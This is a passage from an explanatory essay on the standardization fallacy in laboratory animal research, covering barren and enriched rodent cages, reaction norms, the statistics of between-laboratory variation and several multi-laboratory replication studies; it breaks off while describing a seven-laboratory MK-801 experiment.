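# The standardization fallacy: barren cages, enriched housing and the validity of research, from laboratory mice to emulated brains

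## Why laboratory cages are bare, and what is in dispute

The standardization fallacy is an alleged mistake in the design of animal experiments. A researcher makes the animals and their surroundings as alike as possible, so that the animals differ less from one another and the effect of a treatment is easier to detect. But the result may then hold only under those conditions, and may fail to appear when another laboratory repeats the study. Hanno Würbel, an animal-welfare scientist, named the fallacy in a letter of 2000. The dispute is mostly about mice and rats. Cait, Cait and colleagues (2022), in *Conventional laboratory housing increases morbidity and mortality in research rodents*, estimate that biomedical research uses at least 120 million of them a year. Most live in small cages that hold little besides food, water and a granular floor covering.

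People who dislike laboratory cages tend to complain both that the cages are all the same and that they are empty, but the two complaints need separate evidence and have different remedies. On the second, critics hold that an empty cage harms the animal in it, perhaps badly enough that the animal no longer makes a good stand-in for a healthy mouse, let alone a healthy person.

### The cage and the mouse

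In *Effects of Cage Enrichment on Behavior, Welfare and Outcome Variability*, Bailoo, Murphy and colleagues (2018) describe the typical mouse cage as a transparent "shoe-box" with bedding, food and water. The European Union's law on laboratory animals, *Directive 2010/63/EU* (2010), requires a cage for adult mice to have at least 330 square centimetres of floor, a little over half a sheet of A4 paper, and 12 centimetres of height. Each mouse must have between 60 and 100 square centimetres of floor, depending on its weight, so the smallest legal cage can hold three heavy mice or five light ones.

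Laboratory mice descend from the wild house mouse and still behave much like it. According to *Housing and husbandry*, guidance from NC3Rs, the British national centre for replacing, refining and reducing animal research, they build nests, burrow, climb and forage when they can. They spend their active hours exploring, memorize where food and shelter are, and keep to edges and avoid open ground. A wild mouse may range over several cubic metres of a building or, in a field, over dozens to hundreds of square metres. Caged rodents cannot range like this, but Cait and colleagues cite work in which rodents crossed electrified grids to reach a running wheel.

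Nests help laboratory mice keep warm. British guidelines set mouse rooms at 20 to 24°C, below the range of about 26 to 34°C in which mice are thermally comfortable. A mouse without nesting material may be cold, but the NC3Rs notes that one with enough material can build a nest that reaches 30 to 32°C inside.

Barren housing is a cage with little beyond food, water and bedding; many papers call it "conventional" or "standard". Enriched housing adds space, structure or materials that let animals do more of what their species does. Even a handful of paper strips for a mouse to build a nest with counts. Bailoo and colleagues compared four levels of enrichment: bedding alone; bedding with nesting material; deeper bedding with nesting material, a tunnel, a shelter and extra height; and a laboratory cage joined by a tunnel to a large pet cage with a ladder, a hammock, a rope bridge and new objects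 every week. Mieske, Hobbiesiefken and colleagues (2022), in *Bored at home?*, point out that some housing considered enriched 25 years earlier, such as a cage with a cardboard tube, now only meets the basic recommendations. A cage called "enriched" in an old paper may therefore be much the same as one called "conventional" in a new paper.

Not every object added to a cage helps the mice. Researchers have used marbles as a stressor in studies of mouse anxiety, and in some strains adding a shelter leads males to fight.

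Stereotypy, a repetitive, unvarying behaviour with no apparent function, is one sign that something is wrong in a cage. A mouse may repeatedly gnaw the same bar, circle at the cage lid, or do backflips.

### Four reasons for an empty cage

Bailoo and colleagues trace the bare shoe-box cage to economics, ergonomics, hygiene and standardization. A small cage with nothing in it saves space, equipment and labour, and it lets keepers see the animals and get hold of them. Mice tend to prefer opaque cages and seem to breed better in them, but transparent ones have become the norm, partly because staff can check on the animals without lifting them out.

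Hygiene is another reason to keep cages bare. The National Research Council's *Guide for the Care and Use of Laboratory Animals* (2011), the main American reference, recommends smooth, impervious surfaces with as few ledges, angles and corners as possible, so that dirt and moisture do not build up. Mice would probably prefer to have the ledges and corners. Cleaning also removes the scent marks by which mice recognize one another, and the NC3Rs warns that this can upset the social hierarchy and increase aggression.

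Standardization, the last of the four reasons, is the only one that concerns the data. According to *Reducing versus Embracing Variation as Strategies for Reproducibility*, scientists introduced it to remove confounding factors, use fewer animals and make results from different institutes comparable. An empty cage is the easiest kind to copy. If a shelter is added, somebody has to choose which one, and one mouse may spend the day inside while another never goes in. Some scientists have worried that animals with more to do will also respond to treatments in more varied ways, and experiments have tested this.

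Standardization is a reason to make cages identical, but a thousand cages with the same nests and wheels are as standardized as a thousand empty ones. It favours empty cages only if enrichment makes the animals' behaviour more varied. If that worry turned out to be baseless, the other three reasons for bare cages would still stand, because labour and rack space would cost as much as before.

European Union law is binding and says that animals "shall" have surroundings complex enough for a wide range of normal behaviour. According to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026), the only amendment to the housing rules since late 2018 concerned cephalopods, zebrafish and passerine birds, and did not change the rules for mouse cages. In the United States, the 2011 Guide mostly uses "should". The *Semiannual Program Review and Facility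 Inspection Checklist* (2026) from OLAW, the federal office for laboratory animal welfare, confirms that institutions under Public Health Service policy still inspect their animal facilities against that edition. The National Academies' *Update of the Guide for the Care and Use of Laboratory Animals* lists the next edition as still "in formation".

### The vocabulary, with one experiment to hang it on

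Suppose a laboratory wants to know whether a drug calms mice. It puts each mouse on an elevated plus-maze, a raised cross with two walled arms and two open ones. It then times how long the mouse stays on the open arms, because calmer mice stay there longer.

Standardization means keeping genotype, housing and procedure the same for all subjects in a study. For example, every mouse might be an eight-week-old female of one inbred strain, kept in one type of cage and tested by the same person at the same hour. This is ordinary practice, and it extends to rearing the animals under "almost identical conditions" (*Using mice from different breeding sites fails to improve replicability of results*). Heterogenization means deliberately varying some conditions within one study, for example by using half the mice at eight weeks old and half at twenty, with both ages in both the drug group and the control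 group.

Within-experiment variation is how much the subjects in one study differ from each other. For example, some undrugged mice may stay on the open arms for 20 seconds and others for 60. The coefficient of variation is the standard deviation divided by the mean. It has no units, so it can be compared across measures. If the undrugged mice average 40 seconds with a standard deviation of 10 seconds, their coefficient is 0.25, which can be compared with the coefficient for body weight even though weight is measured in grams.

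Between-experiment variation is the difference among the results of repeated studies, as when one laboratory finds that the drug adds 25 seconds and another finds that it adds 5. Reproducibility is how closely such results agree; five laboratories that all found a gain of about 15 seconds would have a highly reproducible result. Chance alone will make laboratories disagree somewhat, but in a treatment-by-laboratory interaction, the size or direction of the treatment effect depends on the laboratory. For example, the drug might calm mice in one building and agitate them in another, perhaps for reasons that neither team recorded.

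The remaining terms are three kinds of validity. Internal validity is how confidently one can attribute the extra seconds in this study to the drug rather than to another difference between the groups. External validity is how far the result holds in other conditions, populations or species, such as whether the drug also calms old mice, male mice, mice of another strain, or patients. Construct validity is how well a subject or test represents what it is meant to represent. Time on the open arms has to reflect anxiety rather than, say, a sore foot, and the mouse has to represent a healthy animal if that is what the researcher intends.

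A whole-brain emulation is a computer model meant to reproduce how a particular brain works in enough detail to behave as that brain would. Instead of a cage, it would need a virtual environment, meaning a simulated body and surroundings that give it input and receive its output. Somebody would have to decide how much to put in that environment.

### Fewer animals or better lives

Three principles, known as the Three Rs, guide animal research. As the National Academies summarize them, Replacement means using non-animal models where acceptable ones exist, Reduction means using the fewest animals that will give statistically significant data, and Refinement means minimizing pain and distress and improving well-being. Reduction and Refinement seem to conflict over bare cages.

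The case from Reduction is arithmetic. To compare two groups with the usual 5 per cent significance threshold and an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference, a researcher needs roughly

n ≈ 16 × (s ÷ d)²

animals in each group, where s is the standard deviation among the animals and d is the smallest difference worth detecting. If mice vary with a standard deviation of 20 seconds and the researcher cares about a difference of 10, each group needs about 64 mice. Halve the standard deviation and each group needs 16. Because of the square, modest gains in uniformity save a lot of animals, and *Effect of Population Heterogenization on the Reproducibility of Mouse Behavior* accordingly treats smaller samples as one of the ethical grounds on which people promote standardization. The European Union reasons in a similar way about breeding: animals bred for research, with a known background,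 vary less, and so fewer procedures are necessary.

Refinement supports giving mice nests and shelters, which might make their results either more or less variable. If the standard deviation rose from 10 seconds to 11, the same calculation would require about 20 mice per group instead of 16. That would not necessarily justify the bare cage, since one would still have to ask whether using 16 deprived mice is preferable to using 20 comfortable ones. However, the National Research Council notes that animals which react more strongly to stress give more variable data, so enrichment could allow smaller groups by calming them. Enrichment would then serve both Reduction and Refinement.

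The formula also has no term for the laboratory. It gives the number of mice needed to detect a difference under one set of conditions, but does not indicate whether the difference would appear under another. Researchers traditionally assumed that standardizing across experiments would solve this problem too, by reducing variation between experiments as well as within them.

### Two arguments and their remedies

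Critics of uniformity dispute that assumption. No two laboratories can match everything, since they have different caretakers and their mice carry different gut microbes. Because each laboratory holds its own conditions constant, its mice resemble one another more than they resemble mice elsewhere. If the drug's effect depends on any of those conditions, each laboratory will precisely measure the effect under its own, and the result may not hold in another. Voelkl and Würbel (2021), in *A reaction norm perspective on reproducibility*, regard this as a generally overlooked part of the explanation for failed replications. The argument does not depend on the cage being bad for the mouse.

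The argument against bare cages starts with the individual mouse, which may develop differently if it cannot nest, burrow, run or hide. The National Research Council accepts that an environment which fails to meet an animal's needs may lead to abnormal brain development, physiological dysfunction and behavioural disorders. A researcher who meant to study an ordinary mouse is then studying a deprived one, which is a failure of construct validity. Harm to the animal matters morally whether or not it affects the data, and a miserable mouse may still provide valid data on a narrow question about its liver. Cait and colleagues, who looked for effects of housing on disease and death, say that evidence of biological change is necessary but not sufficient to show that bare cages produce poor data.

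The two arguments are easy to mix up because both end in results that fail to carry over. Sherwin (2004), in *The influences of standard laboratory cages on rodents*, calls the responses of animals from standard housing "often unrepresentative and idiosyncratic" and concludes that the data probably have reduced external validity. "Unrepresentative" fits the worry about deprived animals, and "idiosyncratic" fits the worry about local results.

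Either fault can occur without the other. If every laboratory used the same empty cage and found the same drug effect, there would be no failed replications, but the effect might still exist only in deprived mice. A laboratory with good housing and healthy animals, all of one strain and one age, could publish a finding that a neighbouring laboratory fails to replicate.

| | Uniform: the same for every mouse | Varied: different on purpose |
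|---|---|---|
| **Barren** | Identical empty cages, one strain, one age. Results may be local and subjects may be abnormal. | Empty cages, but mice of several ages, tested by several people. Results should be less local; subjects may still be abnormal. |
| **Enriched** | The same nest material, shelter and wheel in every cage. Subjects should be closer to normal; results may still be local. | Nests and shelters for all, with several layouts and several ages of mouse. Meets both objections, if both are sound, and takes the most work. |

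Current practice is moving slowly toward cages that are enriched but still uniform. NIH's *Environmental Enrichment for Rodents* (2026), guidance for the US National Institutes of Health's own laboratories, recommends that every programme adopt at least two forms of enrichment, such as nesting material plus one other item for mice. The stated aim of this common minimum is to limit variability between facilities, and programmes that want to go further must consider whether they are introducing new research variables. Critics of barren cages can welcome this as a start, but it does not address the objection to uniformity.

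A study that keeps half its mice in barren cages and half in enriched ones does not fit neatly into the table. Varying the housing can show whether the drug's effect depends on it, which most studies cannot do, but half the mice still live in barren cages.

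## The argument that stricter control makes results less informative

Würbel set out the argument against uniformity in a one-page letter to *Nature Genetics*, *Behaviour and the standardization fallacy* (2000). At the time, geneticists were disabling mouse genes and testing how the mutants behaved. A year earlier, Crabbe and colleagues had reported that differences between mouse strains could depend on which of three carefully matched laboratories tested them. Würbel argued for deliberate variation rather than even closer matching between laboratories.

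Würbel's letter begins with the two aims of standardization, which are to make experiments more sensitive and to make their results agree more closely. Macrì and Richter (2015), in *The Snark was a Boojum*, quote a textbook's claim that standardization increases "the reproducibility of group mean results from one experiment to another". Würbel objects that researchers pursue these aims at the expense of external validity.

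Würbel then imagines a laboratory that standardizes perfectly, so that every mouse is an exact copy of every other and lives through the same events. All the drugged mice would respond identically, and so would all the controls. Testing twelve of each would therefore give the same answer as testing one of each. The experiment would become a single-case study, with what he calls "zero information gain".

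Taken literally, "zero" is too strong. A single case can show that an effect is possible, which refutes a claim that it never occurs, and one laboratory's result is some evidence of what the next will find. But measuring how much cases differ takes at least two, so a single case provides no information about that variation, and testing more copies of the same mouse does not add any.

Standardization pushes experiments towards the limiting case, but real laboratories do not get close to it. *Lifetime development of behavioural phenotype in the house mouse (Mus musculus)* describes 40 female mice of one inbred strain that lived under the same strict regime, with the same caretaker and cage-cleaning time. They still differed considerably in how far they ran in an open arena. Some of the difference was stable, since the distance a mouse ran at 85 days of age accounted for 13 per cent of the variation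 at 120 days.

Würbel's remedy is systematic variation, or heterogenization, which he defends more fully in *Behavioral phenotyping enhanced* (2002). Every animal experiment is a compromise between abstraction, which makes a project practicable, and complexity, which makes it resemble the thing it models. Textbooks generally favour abstraction. He thinks this can seriously weaken studies of learning, memory or anxiety, because the environment affects these traits so strongly. The worry is older than his letter. *Reproducibility of preclinical animal research improves with heterogeneity of study samples* (Voelkl, Vogt and colleagues, 2018) cites the statistician Ronald Fisher's *The Design of Experiments* (1935) as a theoretical source for it.

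The letter does not mention barren cages. Würbel made the case against them in a 2001 article. *Housing matters*, Würbel's 2002 conference abstract, discusses both that argument and the one about variation, and treats the problems they describe as separate flaws in the testing of mutant mice. This section covers only the argument about variation.

### Reaction norms

That argument holds only if treatment effects change with conditions. Biologists describe this kind of dependence with a reaction norm, the curve that relates an environmental condition to the expected trait in an animal of a given genotype. Voelkl and Würbel write it as E(y|x) = h(x), where x is the condition (such as temperature), y is the trait, and h is the reaction norm. The biologist Richard Woltereck introduced the term in 1909, in a study of water fleas.

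As Macrì and Richter explain, a young water flea (*Daphnia*) that smells a predator grows a protective helmet, while one with the same helmet genes in predator-free water does not. Suppose a geneticist disables a gene that the helmet requires and tests the fleas only in predator-free water. Mutant and normal fleas look alike, so the geneticist concludes that the gene does not affect body shape. A colleague whose water smells of fish finds a large effect. Both experiments were done correctly, and using more fleas would not have changed either result.

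A drug experiment involves two curves, one for treated animals and one for controls. Suppose that undrugged mice in the plus-maze spend 40 seconds on the open arms in a room at 20°C and 50 seconds in a room at 26°C. If drugged mice spend 46 and 56 seconds, temperature affects the mice but not the conclusion, since the drug adds 6 seconds in either room. If drugged mice spend 46 and 50 seconds, the drug adds 6 seconds in the cool room and nothing in the warm one. Laboratories at different temperatures would disagree about the drug only in the second case, where the curves are not parallel. Housing can change the effect of a gene in this way. Rampon and colleagues (2000) found that enrichment overcame the memory deficits of mice that lacked a receptor in the hippocampus.

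Disagreement between studies is easy to explain when somebody has recorded the condition that matters. Voelkl and Würbel illustrate this with 25 hypothetical studies whose results look scattered until one sorts them by room temperature, after which they follow a line. Unrecorded conditions are harder to deal with. Laboratories already control most of the influences they know to be large, such as lighting, cage size and food, and many use inbred mice. Many small influences remain, including noise, smells, gut microbes and the people who handle the animals. Voelkl and Würbel expect the combined effect of these influences to follow roughly a bell curve. They also note that as standardization removes other variation, these influences account for a larger share of the variation that remains. Their share can grow even if the amount of variation they cause does not, and some statements of the argument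 blur this distinction.

### What more mice and tighter control can buy

Suppose that k laboratories each test n treated and n control animals, and that somebody averages their k results. The variance of the estimated effect (the square of its standard deviation) is

s²(TL)/k + 2s²/(kn)

where s(TL) is the standard deviation of the drug's true effect from one laboratory to another, and s is the standard deviation among animals that receive the same treatment in the same laboratory.

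The term 2s²/(kn) is the ordinary error from testing a limited number of animals. Each group's average has a variance of s²/n, the difference between two groups has twice that, and averaging over k laboratories divides it by k. The term s²(TL)/k arises because the k laboratories are only a sample of those that might have done the study. It contains neither n nor s, so using more mice or controlling them more tightly doesn't reduce it. Jaljuli, Kafkafi and colleagues (2023) make the same point in *A multi-lab experimental assessment reveals that replicability can be improved*, using an equivalent formula for a single laboratory. They write s²(TL) as twice an interaction variance, because each of the two groups contributes its own interaction with the laboratory.

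Suppose the drug increases time on the open arms by 6 seconds, averaged over all laboratories, with s(TL) = 3 and s = 4. The true gain is then between 3 and 9 seconds in about two-thirds of laboratories. One laboratory tests 12 mice per group.

The error from testing a limited number of mice has a variance of 2 × 16 ÷ 12 = 2.67, so its standard deviation is 1.63 seconds. The laboratory can see only this error in its own data, so it reports a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.96 × 1.63, or 3.2 seconds, either side of its result. But the full variance is 9 + 2.67 = 11.67, which gives a standard deviation of 3.4 seconds. The reported interval therefore extends only 0.94 standard deviations either way and covers the average effect about 65 per cent of the time.

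Suppose the laboratory now tightens its procedures and halves s to 2. The interval also halves, to 1.6 seconds either side, but the true standard deviation of the estimate falls only from 3.4 to 3.1, so coverage drops to about 39 per cent. Keeping s at 4 and using 48 mice per group instead of 12 would have the same result.

The narrow interval is valid for that laboratory, since it covers the drug's effect under those conditions 95 per cent of the time. It is a mistake to read it as an interval for the drug's effect in general. This mistake can also produce false positives. If the drug's average effect were zero, the first laboratory would still report a significant effect about 35 per cent of the time, and the more strictly controlled one about 61 per cent.

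Stricter control also makes replication less likely. Voelkl and Würbel suggest counting a repeat study as successful if its estimate falls within the original study's confidence interval. With no interaction, an identical repeat would pass this test about 83 per cent of the time, since chance alone causes some failures. In the example, a repeat in another laboratory passes about 49 per cent of the time, and about 28 per cent after both laboratories tighten their controls.

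Spreading the same number of mice over more laboratories works much better. With four laboratories and 3 mice per group in each, s²(TL)/k falls from 9 to 2.25 while the other part stays at 2.67, so the standard deviation of the estimate drops from 3.4 to 2.2 seconds.

Voelkl and colleagues did something similar with real data. They took 50 published studies of whether cooling reduces brain damage in rodents after a stroke, and treated the combined average reduction of 47.8 per cent as the true effect. They then drew simulated animals from one, two, three or four studies, always with 12 animals per group in total, and repeated this 100,000 times. The table shows their coverage figures beside those from the worked example, where the interval stays at 3.2 seconds either side.

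| Laboratories | Animals per group in each | Standard deviation of estimate, worked example | Coverage, worked example | Coverage, simulated stroke studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 3.4 | 65% | 48% |
| 2 | 6 | 2.7 | 77% | 73% |
| 3 | 4 | 2.4 | 82% | 83% |
| 4 | 3 | 2.2 | 85% | 87% |

In both columns, adding a second laboratory helps more than adding a third or fourth. Larger samples from a single laboratory made coverage worse in the simulations too. Coverage improved with the number of laboratories for all 12 other treatments that Voelkl and colleagues examined.

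Voelkl and colleagues conclude that standardization within studies is a major cause of poor reproducibility. This goes further than their simulation, which shows that published results differ between laboratories by much more than the error within each would predict, and that sampling several laboratories helps. Voelkl and colleagues acknowledge that the spread may be larger than a planned trial in several laboratories would produce, because the studies differed in strain, procedure and sometimes species. Poor methods may also account for some of it. The simulation did not test the effect of relaxing control over conditions within a single laboratory.

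Whether the worked example is realistic depends mostly on the size of the interaction relative to the spread among animals. Jaljuli and colleagues measured this ratio for differences between mouse strains, using three laboratories that did not coordinate closely. It was 0.57 for female body weight and near or above 1 for the distance mice ran in an open arena. The ratio in the worked example is 0.53 before the laboratory tightens its control and 1.06 after, so neither version is unrealistic. Three laboratories can give only a rough estimate, though, and the ratio may be different for drug effects than for strain differences.

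### Does tighter control make things worse, or just fail to help?

When s fell from 4 to 2, the results of different laboratories came slightly closer together, but each laboratory's confidence in its own result matched the spread of results less well. Advocates of variation sometimes write as though standardization makes laboratories disagree more, which the formula does not imply.

Tighter control can make laboratories disagree more, but only if it increases s(TL). Suppose the drug works better in young mice and every laboratory uses mice of mixed ages. Each laboratory then averages over age, so age contributes only to the spread among its animals, s. If each laboratory instead uses mice of a single age, and the ages differ between laboratories, age contributes to s(TL) instead. If s falls from 4 to 3 while s²(TL) rises from 9 to 13, the standard deviation of a single laboratory's estimate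 rises from 3.4 to 3.8 seconds, even though the animals within each experiment vary less.

If all the laboratories use eight-week-old mice, s falls to 3 and s(TL) does not change. The standard deviation is then 3.2, a small improvement, but the results now apply only to eight-week-old mice. The standardization fallacy was defined by this trade-off, in which reproducibility rises and external validity falls. How much shared rules improve agreement between laboratories is an empirical question. *Testing the reproducibility of ecological studies on insect behavior* cites a study of drug effects in mice in which a common protocol substantially reduced the variation between laboratories. Its own insect experiments still produced treatment-by-laboratory interactions under shared protocols.

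### Objections

Some biologists would say that an interaction is a finding and should not be treated as a threat to reproducibility. *Reducing versus Embracing Variation as Strategies for Reproducibility* gives an example. Genetically similar mice from four vendors differed in how easily they caught *Salmonella*, and researchers traced the difference to resident gut bacteria that compete with *Salmonella* for resources. They would not have discovered this if the mice had all responded alike.

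Würbel can accept this objection, since one of his reasons for systematic variation is to detect biologically important interactions, which a study cannot find if it holds the relevant condition at one value. But the objection does count against making the average effect the target. If a drug adds 6 seconds in half of all laboratories and subtracts 6 in the other half, its average effect is zero, which is accurate but of little use. Detecting the reversal requires several animals per group under each condition, so it usually takes more animals than estimating an average.

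Another objection is that a scientist looking for a basic mechanism may need only one condition to find out whether a pathway exists, and extra variation could hide it. *Reducing versus Embracing Variation as Strategies for Reproducibility* takes roughly this view, holding that tight control matters most in fundamental work on how a disease arises, while work meant to lead to treatments may need tests in more varied animals. Voelkl and colleagues concede part of the point. They recommend studies in several laboratories for the late stages of preclinical testing and accept that logistics may rule them out earlier.

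This seems right, but it applies only to modest claims. A failed replication elsewhere wouldn't refute "this pathway can produce anxiety in these mice", but it might refute "this gene controls anxiety". Würbel adds that if a finding holds only under one laboratory's husbandry, the money and animals used to produce it are hard to justify.

The most practical objection is that variation reduces statistical power, the chance of detecting a real effect. *Experimental Designs for Preclinical Neuroscience Experiments*, a guide of February 2026, describes reducing variation as the key to using fewer animals and getting more reliable results. Voelkl, Würbel and colleagues (2021) acknowledge that controlled heterogenization may reduce power. In the stroke simulations with 12 animals per group, using four laboratories instead of one cut the rate of missed effects from 18 to 13 per cent, but with 6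 per group, using three laboratories instead of one raised it from 30 to 36 per cent.

In the worked example, four laboratories give a better estimate than one, but a valid 95 per cent interval for the average effect requires estimating s(TL) from just four results. The interval is then about 7 seconds either side, so an average gain of 6 seconds would often fail to reach significance. With twelve laboratories, each testing one mouse per group, it would shrink to about 4 seconds either side. The single laboratory reported a narrower interval, 3.2 seconds either side, but that interval was not valid for the average effect.

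Jaljuli and colleagues took 152 comparisons between mice from five published studies and repeated them in three laboratories. They counted a difference as replicable if it was statistically significant across the three laboratories together. By that criterion, 53 differences were replicable and 99 were not, but the original studies had found 59 of those 99 significant. Adding an estimate of the interaction (how much a difference varies between laboratories) to each original study's error reduced the 59 to 12. It also reduced the share of replicable differences that the original studies detected, from 87 to 66 per cent. Using a stricter significance threshold, 0.005 instead of 0.05, was less effective. It left 24 of the 59 and detected 72 per cent of the replicable differences. Three laboratories will miss some real differences, so a few of the 99 may be replicable after all. Even so, losing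 11 sound results to remove 47 doubtful ones seems worthwhile for most purposes.

Michael Festing, a specialist in the design of animal experiments, has long promoted designs that allow controlled variation. In a randomized block design, the researcher divides the experiment into small blocks, such as litters or days of testing. Animals within a block are as alike as possible, and the researcher randomly assigns each treatment to one of them. Blocks may differ from one another because treatments are compared within each block. In *The “completely randomised” and the “randomised block” are the only experimental designs*, Festing (2020) mentions an example in which blocking increased power as much as using about 40 per cent more animals. A researcher can also include both sexes or several strains as additional factors, often without using more animals in total.

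Festing blames irreproducibility on bad design. Many researchers assign animals to groups at random but then keep and process each group together. If the drugged mice all sit on the top shelf, an effect of the shelf can be mistaken for an effect of the drug. Such an error would be a failure of internal validity, unrelated to excessive uniformity. Only 32 of the 100 mouse and rat papers Festing surveyed had an acceptable design, but he did not check whether the badly designed studies were the ones that failed to replicate.

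Festing and Würbel disagree more about the problem than about the solution. Blocks are an excellent way to introduce systematic variation, provided they differ in something that matters. Four batches of mice in one building share a diet, a cage type and a local microbial community. *What is the optimum design for my animal experiment?* therefore recommends batches as a way to make a result more general, but only within that facility's conditions. If, in the worked example, 3 of the 9 units of s²(TL) come from differences between batches and the other 6 come from the building, using four batches reduces the standard deviation from 3.4 to 3.1 seconds, while using four laboratories reduces it to 2.2.

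The immunologists Andrew Macpherson and Kathy McCoy take the opposite approach and propose removing the unmeasured differences in gut microbes that may make laboratories disagree. *Reducing versus Embracing Variation as Strategies for Reproducibility* describes their plan to give germ-free mice a defined set of microbes that stays stable over generations and that other institutes can adopt. They expect this to improve internal validity and agreement between institutes, and to allow smaller samples. It would also reduce s(TL), which using more mice would not do, so it answers the complaint that laboratories cannot be matched more directly than the other objections do.

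Standardizing the microbes that mice carry is also hard. Researchers have developed defined microbial communities since the 1980s, and one of the newer ones stayed fairly stable and was successfully transferred to other institutes, provided that the mice ate a standardized diet. Scientists use these communities mainly to study how microbes and hosts interact, and seldom to make ordinary experiments comparable. Caretakers, noise and smells would still differ between buildings. Results from such mice might also fail to carry over to animals with richer microbial communities. One reason for concern is that when researchers transferred laboratory mouse embryos into wild mothers, the offspring acquired wild microbes and had immune profiles like those of wild mice. Their microbial communities also withstood environmental changes better than those of conventional laboratory mice, which suggests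 that decades of cleanliness may have left laboratory mice more sensitive to small differences between animal houses.

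## The same experiment repeated in several laboratories

Laboratories that share a protocol still have different staff, buildings and microbes, so if the argument against uniformity is right, some of their results should disagree. Measuring how much they disagree, and on what, requires running the same experiment in several laboratories.

### Three laboratories and eight strains of mice

In the late 1990s, John Crabbe, Douglas Wahlsten and Bruce Dudek ran the same experiment on mice in Portland, Edmonton and Albany. They were testing the assumption that a different building or apparatus might raise or lower every strain's average score but would not change the pattern of differences between strains. For example, every strain might spend ten seconds longer on the open arms of the plus-maze in Albany than in Edmonton, but the bolder strain would be ahead by the same amount in both cities. According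 to the University of Alberta's *Mouse Behaviour*, people sometimes took this assumption on faith.

In *Genetics of mouse behavior*, Crabbe, Wahlsten and Dudek (1999) used the same apparatus and test protocols in three laboratories and matched many features of the animals' surroundings. They ran eight strains, including one with a disabled gene, through six tests at the same time in all three. The strains differed markedly in every test, showing genetic effects that were often large. But average scores also differed between laboratories, and in some tests the size of the strain differences depended on the laboratory.

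In the team's fuller 2003 analysis, all three laboratories found essentially the same strain differences in how much alcohol the mice chose to drink and how well they learned to swim to a visible platform. But strain differences in the plus-maze, in general activity and in the response to cocaine depended strongly on the laboratory, so the assumption failed for some of the most common tests in behavioural genetics.

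Crabbe and colleagues warned that studies of mutant mice might give results peculiar to one laboratory. The risk is greatest for small effects, and disabling one gene will often change behaviour less than swapping one strain for another. In the worked example of the previous section, the drug's true effect varied between laboratories with a standard deviation of 3 seconds. With that much variation, an average gain of 6 seconds would become a loss in about 2 per cent of laboratories, compared with about 25 per cent for an average gain of 2 seconds.

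It is also hard to tell which conditions differed between the laboratories. In a chapter for the National Academies, Crabbe writes that such interactions occur even when nobody can identify their exact environmental source.

### Psilocybin in five laboratories

Five teams at Stanford, the University of California San Francisco and the University of California Berkeley published a similar study of psilocybin in *Nature Neuroscience* in November 2026. Psilocybin, the hallucinogen in magic mushrooms, is a candidate treatment for depression and post-traumatic stress disorder. Earlier results had conflicted in both people and animals.

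According to The Transmitter's *Psychedelics research in rodents has a behavior problem*, the teams gave about 200 mice the same dose. *Sex-dependent effects of psychedelics*, a review of rodent studies, puts the dose at 2 milligrams per kilogram and describes the mice as adults of both sexes from one inbred strain. The teams tested the mice in an elevated plus-maze and an open arena, and timed how long they struggled when hung by the tail or made to swim. Researchers often interpret giving up early as a sign of something like depression.

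The immediate effects were consistent. EARA's *Mouse study sheds light on reproducibility of psilocybin research*, a summary from the European Animal Research Association, reports that ten minutes after the injection the mice were more anxious and avoidant and showed weaker fear responses. They also twitched their heads, a standard sign that a hallucinogen is active in a mouse. (*Sex-dependent effects of psychedelics* describes the change in anxiety measures as a reduction, probably because mice spent less time in the open.)

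A day later, the pooled results showed no consistent effect on anxiety, depression-like behaviour, fear or sociability. These later effects matter more for medicine, because the hope is that one dose will help patients long after the drug has worn off. Boris Heifets, a member of the team, told The Transmitter that if mice do not change as people do, the underlying biological changes may be irrelevant. This concern is about construct validity, and it would remain even if all five laboratories had agreed perfectly.

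EARA says the teams traced the differing outcomes to the sex of the caretaker, how long the mice had to get used to handling, the supplier, the size of the test enclosures, and the time of day of the injection. All five are plausible, and Voelkl and colleagues cite separate evidence for the effect of caretaker sex, a 2014 experiment in which the smell of men stressed rodents and dulled their pain.

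But these factors are only possible causes. EARA describes no experiment that varied one of the five while holding the other four constant, and comparing five laboratories cannot separate their effects. If the two laboratories with male caretakers also had the largest enclosures, for example, nobody could tell which factor had altered the behaviour. With as many candidate factors as laboratories, some combination of them will fit almost any pattern of results.

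Chance may also explain part of the disagreement. Two hundred mice is about 40 per laboratory. Even if each laboratory had 40 treated mice and 40 controls, and gave every animal every test, a true effect of half a standard deviation would reach significance in only about three of the five. The five could therefore have published conflicting papers on that effect even if their conditions had been identical. Real laboratories always differ in some way, so anyone looking for a reason for the conflict would have found a difference to attribute it to.

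### Insects by post and by train

The logic of reaction norms applies to any animal. For *Testing the reproducibility of ecological studies on insect behavior*, biologists ran the same three experiments in Münster, Bielefeld and Jena. In one, they withheld food from half of 60 sawfly larvae, dropped each larva five centimetres onto a dish, and timed how long it played dead. They expected hungry larvae to start moving sooner. In another, they recorded whether green and brown grasshoppers sat on patches of their own colour, five times a day for ten days. The third tested whether flour beetles and their larvae preferred flour that contained the beetles' defensive secretions.

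The teams tried to match conditions across the three laboratories. All three received their sawfly larvae by post, and the grasshoppers used in Jena travelled by train for about as long as those bound for the other two cities. However, each laboratory obtained its own cabbage, grass and flour.

In 83 per cent of cases, the replicates reproduced the overall finding on whether a treatment had an effect, and in 66 per cent they reproduced the overall size of the effect. Each experiment had already given a significant result in one of the laboratories, so a random sample of published insect studies would probably replicate less often. The grasshoppers were also wild-caught and therefore more varied than inbred mice, so laboratories can evidently disagree even when their animals are not nearly identical.

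The biologists recommend deliberate variation as part of the solution, but their experiments do not test it, because every laboratory followed the shared protocol, with no looser version for comparison. The mouse-strain and psilocybin trials have the same limitation. They show that results still differ somewhat when laboratories run the same experiment, but not whether closer matching reduced or increased the differences. Testing that would require the same laboratories to run the experiment under both a strict and a looser protocol.

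### Seven laboratories with and without a shared protocol

Arroyo-Araujo, Voelkl and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic assessment of the replicability and generalizability of preclinical findings*, repeated the same experiment in seven academic and commercial laboratories in Europe, Israel and the United States. Würbel co-wrote the paper, and its result is awkward for the stronger versions of his own argument.

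Each laboratory injected mice of one inbred strain with either salt water or MK-801, a drug that makes mice run about more, and measured how far each mouse travelled in 15 minutes in an open arena. At first the laboratories mostly followed their own habits. Their arenas were round or square, white, grey or black, and lit at 20 to 350 lux. Some mice had an hour to get used to the room and others had none.

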